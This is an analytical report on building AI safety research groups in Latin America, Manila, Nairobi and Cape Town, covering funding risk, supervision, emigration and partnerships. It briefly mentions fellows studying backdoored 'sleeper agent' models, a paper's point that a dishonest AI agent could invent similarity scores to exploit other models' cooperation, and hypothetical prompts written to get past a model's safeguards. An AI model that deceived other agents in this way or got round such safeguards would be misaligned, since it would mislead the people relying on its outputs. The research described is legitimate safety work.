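The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed too. The fund had begun making large grants for AI safety and related causes earlier that year. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has brought many people into AI safety. Its groups in Latin America had to cancel outreach across the region, even though their work hadn't become any worse, because they had relied on money whose source they couldn't inspect or control.

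Coefficient Giving has since been the main funder of AI safety groups in Latin America, giving a handful of grants that total $800,000 by one rough estimate. Many of the region's groups would struggle financially if it changed its priorities, and the usual remedy is to find a second funder.

Suppose, for illustration, that an institute needs one grant a year and that its only funder approves each application with probability 0.8. The chance of getting the money five years in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If there is a second funder that is just as likely to approve, decides independently and could cover the whole budget alone, the institute goes without money only when both refuse in the same year, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The chance of being funded all five years then rises to 0.96⁵, or about 0.82.

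The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the two funders decide independently. Suppose the second funder copies the first funder's decision half the time and otherwise decides independently. The chance that both refuse in a given year is then 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12, three times the 0.04 under full independence.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of money in any one year | Chance of money in all five years |
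|---|---|---|
| One funder | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Two independent funders | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Two funders, the second copying the first half the time | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Two funders, the second always copying the first | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The 0.82 figure also depends on both funders deciding afresh every year, so that one that refused last year may return. If a refusal is final, the institute survives only if at least one funder says yes five years in a row, and its chance of survival falls to about 0.55 even if the two funders' decisions are completely independent.

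AI safety funders influence each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000 to the Cape Town fellowship on condition that the organisers found another $35,000, though the organisers expected the foundation to waive the condition. SFF offers matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give. These arrangements can bring in new donors, but a group refused by one funder can lose a second grant as a result. Donors at Lightcone Commons include Tallinn, whose money SFF distributes, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving. They can choose different evaluators, but a founder who makes a poor impression there may lose several potential funders at once.

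A group can reduce the risk without finding another funder by getting longer grants. If the single funder in the example gave two years' money at a time, the institute would need only three approvals to get through five years, and its chance of doing so would rise from 0.33 to 0.51. So a founder offered a choice between a large one-year grant and a slightly smaller two-year grant should usually take the two-year grant.

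Having two grants protects an organisation against losing one only if either grant alone could keep it open. AI Safety South Africa couldn't replace its general support with its $134,000 grant for evaluation research, because it can't use that grant to run courses or pay for unrelated work. NAAMII has had many funders over the years but still lacks core funding.

### Whose agenda

Nearly all philanthropic money for AI safety in Latin America is foreign, and much of it comes from American donors with links to effective altruism. Local universities and ministries are wary of appearing to be part of a foreign campaign, so they are less willing to host or fund safety groups. The groups therefore stay dependent on the foreign donors whose involvement caused the suspicion. India's laws on foreign funding come partly from a similar suspicion.

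The worry that foreign funders will set the research agenda has some basis. In the Cape Town programme, the Cooperative AI Foundation supplied most of the early money, and the fellows were to work mainly on its research objectives, such as the safety of systems with many AI agents. A "wildcard" track for other subjects depended on another funder paying for it. One of the programme's stated aims is to shape the African AI safety research agenda, which is harder when a foundation abroad chooses most of the questions.

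Foreign funders don't always set the research agenda. The Gates Foundation helps pay for NAAMII's ultrasound research, but Nepali researchers lead it. Safety research is harder to justify to a local minister, who can't see its benefits in a clinic. Groups that study attacks in local languages or fraud against local banks can explain who benefits more easily than groups that study only the internal workings of foreign models.

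Core funding gives a group more freedom to choose such questions than project funding does. Publishing the accounts also helps. INSAIT would have been in a stronger position in November 2026 if it had published its accounts before its critics asked. Local support can start very small. For example, the organisers of the Mexican hackathon got free venues, and with them local partners who had chosen to be associated with the work.

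## Recruiting, training and keeping researchers

A founder with core funding can offer a research job but may not find anyone qualified to take it. Supervisors are much scarcer than beginners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about 1% of applicants won one of the ten places in AI Safety South Africa's Cape Town fellowship, which implies roughly a thousand applications. A supervisor has to pick a question that a newcomer can answer in a few months, know which approaches have already failed, and notice when an exciting result comes from a bug in the code. Most people need years of research to learn this, and by then they can earn far more in London or San Francisco.

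Leading companies also recruit trainees just as they become useful. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its safety fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. Goodfire (2025), an interpretability company in San Francisco, announced a full-time fellowship in its own office and offered exceptional fellows a chance at a permanent research job. Foreign employers can also hire people without asking them to move. Kyle Reynoso, for example, taught part-time for a training programme in Manila, while his day job was as a machine-learning engineer for an Australian start-up.

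Beginners can teach each other the basics, but they can't reliably check each other's research. A country with no supervisors therefore has to get supervision from outside, while one with a few can train more. The founders of the Manila programme, WhiteBox Research, were close to being beginners themselves when they tried to train researchers.

### WhiteBox Research in Manila

Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic founded WhiteBox Research in August 2023 to train people in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Urzo was a part-time independent researcher who had attended online workshops run by the fellowship provider MATS. Tahimic was a fourth-year computer science student. Tan had co-founded the Philippines' effective altruism group and was to handle marketing, operations and project management.

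The founders chose a narrow subject, interpretability, because they thought a group with deep expertise in one area could do better than a general course. Interpretability also suits people without a supervisor nearby, because a beginner can quickly test an idea on a small model. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had published a list of 200 open problems, so the founders didn't need a senior colleague to think of questions, though they still needed someone to judge the answers.

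The founders asked for $73,460 to fund the equivalent of 1.9 full-time staff for nine months. Renan Araujo, a Manifund regrantor who had searched for talent in Brazil through Condor Camp, gave them $12,000. He thought finding experienced mentors would be their main challenge and worried that they were too junior to run an organisation. He still thought the grant was worthwhile, partly because funders had tried so few programmes outside the hubs that even a failure would be informative. Small donors added $420, and the Long-Term Future Fund approved $61,460 in November 2023.

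**Selection.** The team spent about a month on publicity, including an online discussion of careers that drew 27 people, four of whom later won places. WhiteBox received 53 applications and accepted 13 people, using three stages:

1. Applicants solved Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that separates two sets of pictures. They also wrote essays about two articles on AI alignment.
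2. They solved coding problems that were tricky even with the help of GPT-4, then a leading model.
3. They had an unstructured interview.

The first two stages test reasoning and persistence more than knowledge, in line with the founders' plan to filter for motivation first and ability second. The 13 people admitted had an average age of 21 and included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics and a 19-year-old who had just raised money for a start-up. Some of the applicants WhiteBox rejected knew more about machine learning. The founders accepted that they would have to teach more of the prerequisites, which left less time for interpretability before the research began.

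The training phase ran from 24 February to 11 May 2024. Participants committed 10 to 15 hours a week, including an eight-hour session every Saturday. They studied the material beforehand and did exercises in the sessions. This let the founders collect the teaching material once and spend their time helping people who were stuck. Ten of the 13 participants went on to a research phase from June to August. Everyone who finished both phases received 10,000 pesos, about $178.

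In the original plan, Urzo and Tahimic would advise the participants while an outside researcher advised Urzo and Tahimic. Gaurav Yadav, commenting on the proposal, doubted that a team with only one experienced person could mentor 10 to 15 people. The founders largely shared this doubt about the research phase and looked for outside mentors. In spring 2024, with the research phase approaching, they still wanted two to four more. They asked each mentor to meet one or two fellows by video for about 45 minutes a week, and offered in return to have fellows work on the mentor's own project.

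Three mentors agreed to take part. At 45 minutes a week, a fellow would get just under ten hours of mentoring over the three months, or one hour for every 13 to 20 hours of work. That is enough time for a mentor to guide a project but not to read the code closely. Six fellows each worked alone on an open problem. Two joined an Apart Research project on dangerous cybersecurity abilities, and two others studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. Placing fellows in another organisation's project is a sensible way to get them supervision, because that organisation has its own reasons to check the work.

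Tahimic left WhiteBox for health reasons in spring 2024. Tahimic filled only 0.4 of its 1.9 full-time-equivalent posts but was one of the two people who were supposed to teach. Luckily, the team had hired Reynoso as a teaching assistant in February, and it gave Reynoso more responsibility and a longer contract.

In its appeal for a second round, WhiteBox Research published its targets and the probability of reaching each one, averaged over its three team members' forecasts. Each 2025 probability assumes that WhiteBox had met the matching 2024 target, so multiplying it by the 2024 probability gives the chance of meeting both.

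| Goal | Target for 2024 | Forecast | Further target for January–May 2025 | Forecast | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems solved or substantially advanced | 4 by September | 54% | 8 more | 55% | 30% |
| Fellows who win a half-time or larger safety fellowship, job or grant because of the programme | 1 | 75% | 2 more | 65% | 49% |
| Fellows spending at least 10 hours a week on relevant study or projects | 4 | 79% | 4 more | 89% | 70% |

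The founders told donors that they had about a 30% chance of meeting their main research goal for both years. Few organisations give donors such forecasts, and more should. But the targets also became easier over time. The target in the 2023 proposal was three people able to do serious interpretability research, as shown, for instance, by winning a place at MATS. By spring 2024 the goal was one full-time fellowship. In the later appeal, they also counted half-time places, including ones that didn't require fellows to publish anything. The founders probably revised the targets as they learned what was realistic, which is reasonable, but a donor who saw only the last version would overestimate the progress.

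By July 2024, four fellows advised by Reynoso had won third place in an Apart hackathon on AI security. A team of Reynoso, one fellow and a third person had won another. Apart invited all five fellows to continue in its research programme, which led the founders to raise one forecast from 52% to 75%. Ten of the 13 participants answered a survey after the training, and on average they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.5 out of 10. On average, they had gone from feeling neutral about a career in the field to ranking it among their top three plans.

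The hackathon prizes are better evidence than the survey, since participants usually like a free course they worked hard to get into. But both are interim results from before the deadlines and WhiteBox's retrospective on the first round, so they don't establish whether the fellows met the targets. The grants and donations of 2023 come to about $5,700 per participant, compared with $20,500 in Cape Town. The true figure is somewhat higher because a later grant covered some of the remaining costs. Most of the savings came from running the programme part-time and paying almost no stipends, which suits students who live with their parents better than graduates who need an income.

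WhiteBox wanted $136,240 for its second round. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it $93,200 in September 2024, according to Manifund's *Brian Tan*, which was enough for a smaller version. The fund has since closed. At least two of WhiteBox's three founders have moved on, including Tan, who now works at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also employs a graduate of the Buenos Aires group.

### The ILINA Program

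Cecil Abungu studied law at Strathmore University in Nairobi and then at Harvard, and coordinates the ILINA Program while working on a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. ILINA started with a broad subject. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. The fellowship was for recent graduates and advanced undergraduates from across English-speaking Africa. The grant was about four times what WhiteBox raised for its first year, and Abungu could already supervise legal research when he received it.

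ILINA later concentrated on AI. In its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it asked for work that would help governments, donors and other researchers understand the risks of advanced AI or decide what to do about them. Its *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* describes the seven governance topics for 2026, all of which concern AI. They include liability for harm that developers could hardly have predicted, protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, and how African governments should adapt European AI law when they have fewer officials to enforce it.

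Most of these topics suit lawyers, whom Nairobi already trains. An experienced liability specialist can probably learn enough about AI within months to supervise a paper on it, but an interpretability supervisor needs a research record that almost nobody in the region has. ILINA's technical track, for people who can program, will therefore need different supervisors.

Stipends are still modest. In an appeal on Manifund, the ILINA Program proposed to pay each junior fellow $12,000, similar to what fellowships on catastrophic risks from AI pay elsewhere. The appeal was $79,950 short of its goal. The 2026 fellowship offers $5,000, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing with an AI-generated description. Fellows attend weekly seminars from April to June, then spend at least 20 hours a week on a project from August to November. Over those four project months, $5,000 is $1,250 a month,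 about twice what the scholars in Buenos Aires receive for similar hours. A law graduate in Nairobi would need another source of income for the rest of the year.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries like India, Brazil and Singapore can have more than a marginal role in preventing an AI catastrophe. It points out that such countries could host the data centres used to train advanced models, employ the workers who rate models' answers during training, and have companies that modify openly released models in dangerous ways. Their governments have also shaped international rules on climate change and patents. Each point depends on a condition, for instance that developers keep releasing powerful models openly, and the argument is much stronger for India than for a small country with no large data centres.

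*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a later paper for a Canadian think tank, describes six ways such systems could harm poorer countries. These include automation taking away their advantage in cheap labour, armed conflicts becoming more destructive, and loss of control over the systems themselves. Two of the paper's five authors were an ILINA researcher still in her undergraduate degree and a former ILINA fellow. The programme thus gave junior people a publication with experienced co-authors, which an isolated graduate struggles to get.

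Marie Victoire Iradukunda, the former fellow, was studying for a master's degree at Harvard Law School when the paper came out. Jean Jeptoo moved from legal practice to become a research scholar at ILINA and is also a legal fellow at AIWI, which works on whistleblower protection (AIWI, *Jean Jeptoo*). Gathoni Ireri, a junior scholar at ILINA, is also a research assistant at the University of Cape Town AI Initiative (Tech Policy Press, *Gathoni Ireri*). ILINA says it has a good record of helping Africans join top fellowships and leading governance organisations. Three careers can't confirm that, but Jeptoo's and Ireri's show that researchers can take a post elsewhere without leaving ILINA. Sharing researchers also lets ILINA keep people whose full salaries it might not be able to afford.

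### Finding supervisors

A returning emigrant gives a new group the most help. Khanal, for example, could supervise people at NAAMII in person every day. But a founder can't count on finding one, because returning usually means accepting lower pay and a less certain future. Almost no safety group can afford salaries like INSAIT's.

A cheaper option is a supervisor who stays abroad, like many of NAAMII's group leaders and WhiteBox's mentors. This works best when the supervisor has a lasting stake in the group. Abungu runs ILINA and publishes with its fellows, so he has far more reason to continue than a volunteer who agreed to one summer of video calls. The supervisor's connections also matter. The acknowledgements in the 2023 paper list established governance researchers, such as Ben Garfinkel and Matthijs Maas, for their help and comments. A first-time author in Nairobi would have had trouble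 getting their attention on their own.

Groups can make better use of a mentor's limited time by hiring a research manager. The manager meets researchers regularly, helps them plan, notices when a project has stalled and makes sure they use the weekly call with the mentor well. In 2024, MATS had two full-time staff doing this work in London during a four-month extension of its fellowship. The extension had 36 scholars in London, Berkeley and elsewhere, and 75% of them published their results as a paper, blog post or code. MATS scholars are a select group with strong mentors, so research management alone doesn't explain this result.

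A research manager needs to be organised and to understand how research works, but doesn't need to have published many papers. Many countries already have such people, perhaps in a university laboratory or a software company. But the manager can't tell a fellow that the method is wrong, so a group with good managers and no mentors may meet its deadlines but produce flawed papers.

Visiting mentors and programmes bring experienced people to the region for a few months. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety, says it chose Cape Town for its first winter fellowship, from November 2026 to February 2027. In Singapore, a three-month fellowship due to end on 4 December 2026 offered weekly advice from mentors at institutions such as Oxford and Tsinghua, a dedicated research manager, and up to $30,000 of computing for each project. SASH's *The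 Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* also lists free housing and a stipend of 5,000 Singapore dollars (roughly US$3,900) a month. One month of that stipend is more than 20 times what a WhiteBox fellow received for their whole programme.

A short visit builds local capacity only if local staff take part in the supervision. A junior researcher who sits in on a mentor's meetings for three months, and then runs some of them, learns things they could not learn from reading. If the visitors bring their own managers and recruit mostly foreigners, the city gains little from their stay.

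### Whom to hire first

A founder who wants an anchor institution should spend the first large research salary on someone who can supervise, even if the same money would pay for two or three graduates. A senior researcher can support several juniors, attract mentors and write stronger grant applications, whereas three juniors without a supervisor will use up a grant and may have little to show the next funder.

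Few new groups can hire an experienced researcher at the start, because such people rarely give up a secure job for six months of funding. A group can more realistically begin with a founder who organises well, a committed supervisor abroad and a research manager on site, then hire a senior researcher once it has at least two years of funding. WhiteBox had an organiser from the start and outside mentors from its first summer. Nobody there held the title of research manager, and the founders did that work themselves.

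An operations post pays for itself when the research time it frees is worth more than the post costs. Suppose an operations lead costs $3,000 a month, the rate proposed in Buenos Aires, and a senior researcher costs $6,000. A full-time lead then has to free half a month of senior researchers' time every month, after subtracting the time they spend managing the lead. That is about 20 hours a week, which one researcher is unlikely to lose to administration, but three researchers would if they each lost seven hours. On these made-up but plausible figures, a half-time post makes sense once there are two senior researchers, and a full-time post once there are three or four.

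A group that runs a training programme reaches the break-even point much earlier, because it has to advertise, read applications, book rooms and pay stipends before anyone does any research. In WhiteBox's first plan, Tan accounted for 0.7 of the 1.9 posts, or 37% of all staff time. A day a week freed for supervision is also worth more than its share of a salary if nobody else can supervise. At WhiteBox's 45 minutes per fellow, eight hours would cover weekly meetings with ten people.

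A fiscal sponsor is usually cheaper than an employee for accounting and legal compliance alone. An 8% fee on a $100,000 budget is $8,000 a year, less than three months of the operations lead's pay. The sponsor won't recruit fellows or find a room, though, so hiring can wait only until those jobs start taking up researchers' time.

Early hires should share a founder's most critical work. WhiteBox survived Tahimic's departure because Reynoso already knew the course and the participants. A group that relies on one person to teach, one to raise funds and one to access the bank account can lose any of them within a week.

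### Send them abroad or keep them at home

Once a group has trained someone well, it has to decide whether to encourage that person to leave. The WhiteBox founders faced a version of this question before they had any money. Yadav thought another hub might be beneficial but wasn't sure how to reconcile that with the idea that people interested in alignment might gain more from visiting Berkeley. The founders agreed that a visit was valuable for anyone with the means, but said that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find it costly or difficult to go, especially when grants were scarce. Although this is a good reason to run a course in Manila, it doesn't settle whether its best graduates should stay there.

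The strongest reason to send people abroad is that they will have better mentors and learn faster. A fellow in Manila had 45 minutes a week with a mentor by video call. A fellow in Goodfire's office can ask a senior colleague about a strange result the same afternoon, and hears about failed experiments that nobody publishes. The CBAI fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reports that members of its first group joined Goodfire and other organisations or established a research group of their own. Programmes like this select promising people, so the results overstate what the location adds. Still, daily contact with experts probably makes a substantial difference to a beginner.

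A researcher inside a leading AI company can affect how it trains and tests its models, while one in Nairobi has to persuade it from outside. This is a good argument for joining such a company if the researcher would do technical work on those models. The argument is weaker for policy researchers, because Kenyan officials have more reason to listen to someone who knows their law and will still be there next year. If Abungu and colleagues are right that some countries in the Global South will matter for data centres, modified open models and international rules, those countries' governments need expert advice too.

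International employers haven't always valued expertise in local policy. Abungu, Malonza and Adan note that when Open Philanthropy was recruiting for AI governance in September 2023, it preferred people who specialised in the policy of the United States, the European Union, Britain or China. An expert on Kenyan or Brazilian policy who wants an international career therefore has a reason to change subject as well as country. The home country then loses the expertise even if the person returns.

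Visa rules prevent many people from moving abroad. The CBAI fellowship requires a work permit, and the two examples it gives are permits that foreign students at American universities can get. A recent graduate in Manila who has never studied in the United States would usually not have one. Araujo also gave visa limits as a reason to fund programmes outside the hubs. Good training in the region is useful whatever one thinks about emigration, because without it, able people who can't get a visa have nowhere to train.

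WhiteBox's founders said in 2023 that a furnished one-bedroom flat in Manila cost $250–400 a month. Their budget, including operations, came to about $4,300 per month of full-time staff work, which was cheaper than London or Berkeley. Even if training in Manila took twice as long, it would be cheaper overall at a third of the monthly cost. But lower costs don't help if trainees lack good supervision and never become independent researchers.

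The value of local knowledge depends on the research subject. WhiteBox's fellows studied the same models with the same tools as people in Berkeley, so living in Manila gave them no scientific advantage. ILINA asks fellows to interview experts about how advanced AI could cause harm in poorer countries and to turn evidence into advice for African ministries, which is much easier to do from within the region. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* likewise calls for home-grown experts who can detect and respond to harm from AI. A Kenyan lawyer who does a doctorate abroad still knows Kenya, but that knowledge becomes outdated, and the lawyer loses contacts there even faster.

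The need for future supervisors is the best argument for keeping researchers in the country, but it can also support sending them abroad. Suppose half of those who go abroad become good enough to supervise, compared with one in ten of those who stay in a country without any supervisors. Ten people would then produce one supervisor if they stayed and five if they left, so sending them abroad gives the home country more supervisors if more than a fifth of them return. That threshold is lower if some of those who remain abroad supervise someone at home for a few hours a week.

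Now suppose the country has gained one good institute, and three in ten of those who stay learn to supervise. Going abroad is then better for the country only if more than 60% of those who leave return. The percentages are invented, but the pattern should hold for realistic ones. Sending people abroad makes the most sense at the beginning, when nobody in the country can teach them, and less sense with each supervisor the country gains.

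Funders therefore most need to know what share of researchers return. The estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad doesn't show how many later go home. It also covers all AI researchers, not just those in safety, who have even fewer jobs to stay for. Founders such as Khanal, Vechev and Abungu all did something notable for their home countries after going abroad, so they aren't representative of the many emigrants who didn't. Training programmes could collect better data cheaply by asking all former participants each year where they live, what they work on and whether they supervise anyone in their home country.

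A programme can get more researchers to return by sending them abroad for a fixed period with a job waiting at home. Guaranteeing one year's work at the Buenos Aires rate costs $36,000 per person, and the programme has to secure that money before the researcher leaves. Otherwise, someone who finishes a fellowship in San Francisco with a job offer there will have no guaranteed job at home to weigh against it.

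## Partnerships with established institutions

A small safety group can seldom guarantee a job to a researcher returning from abroad, but a nearby university may have one to offer. Universities, foundations and companies can also supply what a new group would need years to build. A well-known scientist can mentor fellows who have no local supervisor, and the scientist's employer adds prestige, much as two Swiss universities did for INSAIT. A university can be the legal employer of the group's staff. A foundation may bring research questions as well as money, and a cloud company may donate computing time.

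Partners expect something in return. Mentors get authorship on papers and help with their own research ideas. A foundation gets more people working on its preferred topics, a university gets students and publications, and a company gets publicity. This is reasonable, and a partner that gains nothing will probably lose interest. But there is a danger that the partner will end up with everything that lasts, such as the data, the trained staff and the scientific credit.

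### The Cape Town fellowship

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can reach outcomes that benefit everyone involved, whether dealing with people or each other. From January to April 2026, AI Safety South Africa ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town. The contributions in the table come from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the organisers' appeal on Manifund. The last column is partly guesswork, based on what each organisation does and what the organisers hoped for.

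| Organisation | What it supplied | What it probably gained |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety South Africa | Operations staff and research managers | A track record and international contacts |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Money, research topics and mentors | New researchers on its topics |
| Principles of Intelligence | Its method for running fellowships | Experience of Cape Town as a location |
| University of Cape Town (UCT) AI Initiative | Infrastructure and research positions | Visibility and ideas for its own safety research |
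| Lambda, a cloud company | Computing time | Publicity and possible future customers |

AI Safety South Africa led the project. Its staff had already run two introductory courses with over 100 participants each, so they knew how to organise a programme locally.

The Cooperative AI Foundation had the most influence over the research. Its research director, Lewis Hammond, sat on the advisory committee, mentored fellows and co-wrote one of the papers. The foundation also promotes its topics in other organisations' programmes. According to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, it supports a cooperative AI track within the PIBBSS fellowship.

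The Cape Town staff used the method of Principles of Intelligence, which runs PIBBSS, so they did not have to design a fellowship from scratch. PIBBSS planned to take about 20 researchers for its own winter fellowship in the city, twice as many as the first Cape Town fellowship had.

UCT hosted the closing showcase, which drew more than 80 guests. Lambda's gift probably mattered more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests, because the original budget had only about $410 per fellow for computing.

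When they launched their appeal, the organisers had money for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15 so that fellows could learn from each other. UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, with $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights. About one in 100 applicants got in. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. All eight mentors the foundation names work outside Africa, at institutions such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto.

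### What the fellows produced

The fellowship had produced at least three papers by November 2026. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, then writes opinions and ranks proposed statements. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this worked across 140 debates and 159 agents.

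Opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. The agents may therefore have been expressing the language model's default view instead of their users' views, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

Akash Kundu studied how language models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never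 at 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also worked out when cooperation between similar agents is stable. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. Let *b* be the chance that if one player switches to defecting, the other does too. A player who defects then expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b* points, so cooperating is at least as good when *b* is 0.5 or higher. But in the experiments, some models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. A dishonest agent might exploit this by inventing a high score.

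In the third paper, *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one AI agent asks another for private information, such as a bank account number. In the baseline test, agents always shared the information when there was a need and the right recipient asked, and always withheld it when there was no need and the other agent had no relevant role. They made more mistakes when the need was real but the wrong person asked, for instance when a student was due a refund and a classmate, rather than the billing office, asked for the bank details.

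This is a good return on three months with junior researchers, although none of the projects depended on being in Africa.

### How much stays in South Africa

With ten fellows from eight countries, at most three can have been South African and at most four can have come from Africa. The organisers chose an international cohort because they wanted a worldwide network with links to Cape Town and a place for researchers who can't easily get visas for the usual hubs. These are reasonable aims, but visiting fellows usually take their new skills with them when they leave.

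Each of the three papers has a fellow as first author, though Kundu shares first authorship with Emanuel Tewolde of Carnegie Mellon University. The affiliations are less helpful to South Africa. Low, Duys and Kundu list the fellowship as their affiliation, which isn't a permanent institution, and Kundu's paper names no South African organisation. A database that sorts papers by organisation, like ETO's, would probably credit Kundu's paper to the United States.

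The clearest local gain is the experience that Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at UCT, got as a research manager on the fellowship. Formanek co-wrote two of the papers with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which is useful preparation for supervising research later. Omer Ebead, one of the fellows, is also affiliated with the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa. Their joint paper also lists a Cape Institute for Safe AI, which may be a new name for AI Safety South Africa.

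Fellows also met researchers who already work in the area. In March 2026, AI Safety South Africa and Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab held a joint afternoon workshop where both sides presented their research. One of the Stellenbosch speakers, Gray Manicom, studies how to use interpretability to adapt AI models to African contexts. The workshop was too short to create a research group, but fellows can keep in touch with researchers in Stellenbosch more easily than with researchers in Toronto.

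AI Safety South Africa could keep more of the benefit in the region by reserving a few places for people who intend to stay there. This needn't mean accepting weak candidates, since the organisers say their applicants included Africans who had published at leading machine-learning conferences.

### The African Hub at the same university

UCT also has a partnership that began with a university and public money rather than a small non-profit. On 28 September 2025, UCT launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with a team of 13. The British and Canadian governments fund the hub through the AI for Development programme. The hub is the programme's first lab devoted to policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*.

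The hub's agenda differs from the fellowship's. At the hub's launch, co-leader Jonathan Shock said that existential risks were important but that researchers had paid far less attention to what AI could do to peace and security in Africa. His examples, reported in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025), were election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines safety as making systems reliable and security as defending them against deliberate attack. Neither definition excludes research on loss of control, but a researcher would have to argue for doing it at the hub.

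The UCT AI Initiative lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. In South Africa, an honours degree is usually an extra year after a bachelor's. The hub plans an interdisciplinary honours course and another on technical AI safety in the mathematics department, along with quarterly hackathons and workshops on adversarial testing. If permanent lecturers teach the courses, the university can keep offering them after the grant ends at little extra cost. But a single doctoral place will do little to ease the shortage of supervisors.

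The results so far are modest. The main research described in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) is a project in which the hub works with community organisations to classify and record cases of harm to women and girls. The same chapter covers *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, but the centre published that paper before the hub existed.

The UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* mentions at least six publications, 20 researchers trained and influence on policy in two countries. It names none of the publications or countries, so these are probably targets. The hub still has to deliver the tools for detecting risks in several African languages that the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* promised. It seems to have begun recruiting, since applications closed in August 2026 for the UCT AI Initiative's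 master's fellowship in AI governance and harm mapping, which may be one of the hub's four master's places.

A sister lab at the University of Rwanda has 1 million Canadian dollars for four years, according to IDRC's *AI4D-FCDO Labs*. That is roughly US$180,000 a year, slightly less than the cost of ten Cape Town fellows for three months. If the African Hub has a similar budget, it can support students but few senior researchers.

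The fellowship produced frontier research sooner because it chose people who were nearly ready to do such research and gave them expert mentors. The hub will take longer, but it is more likely to leave courses and graduates in Cape Town. The two could also support each other, since the fellowship's organisers hoped that its results would inform the hub's research.

Corporate partnerships can also create conflicts of interest. The Global Center on AI Governance lists Google as its partner for training African data protection authorities and writing a white paper on cloud policy. Google sells cloud services, and its products handle data that such authorities regulate. This doesn't prove that Google shaped the work, but a safety organisation that may need to criticise a company should publish the terms of any partnership with it.

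### What happened in global health research

Health researchers have dealt with unequal partnerships for much longer. In the worst cases, a foreign team chose the question and held the budget, while local doctors recruited patients and collected samples. The foreign team then analysed the data at home and published the results with its own members as the main authors. Critics call this parachute or helicopter research.

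*Stuck in the middle* (2019), by Bethany Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues, reviewed the authorship of 7,100 papers on health in Africa from 2014 to 2016. About 53% of first authors came from the country the paper was about, but this fell to 23% when the team included someone from a top American university. Of all the papers, 13.5% had no local author. In health research, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually leads the team, so a researcher who is always in the middle of the list will find it harder to win the next job or grant.

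The *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings*, which came out of an EU-funded project in 2018, responds to problems like these. Under the code, researchers should work out with local partners whether a study is relevant locally, and include local researchers wherever possible throughout, from design to data ownership and authorship. In 2021, a group of health researchers and journal editors proposed that international research teams submit a statement with their papers explaining how they had shared the work. Such rules make unfair arrangements easier to see, but a foreign team can still list a local researcher as an author without giving up any control.

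By these standards, the Cape Town fellowship did well on first authorship, and a local organisation ran it. It did less well on the choice of questions, which came largely from the Cooperative AI Foundation's agenda, and the last author of each of the three papers works abroad.

AI safety could easily repeat the worst pattern with language data. A company in San Francisco could pay isiZulu speakers by the hour to write prompts that get past a model's safeguards, then publish the resulting test under its own employees' names. The speakers would have supplied the project's rarest skill and received only a small payment.

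### Terms to agree before the work starts

A founder has the most bargaining power before the partner announces the programme. A written agreement of one or two pages is enough to cover the main terms.

| Term | What can go wrong | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | The partner arrives with a finished list | At least one project that the local group chooses, with money attached |
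| Employment | The partner employs the researchers and the local group books the rooms | Local contracts for the research manager and at least one researcher |
| Authorship | Local researchers end up in the middle of the list | First place for whoever does most of the work, and credit for local supervisors |
| Data | Only the partner has a copy or can approve new uses | A local copy, the right to reuse it and a joint decision on its release |
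| End of the grant | The staff leave and the work stops | A course, equipment or a paid post that continues |

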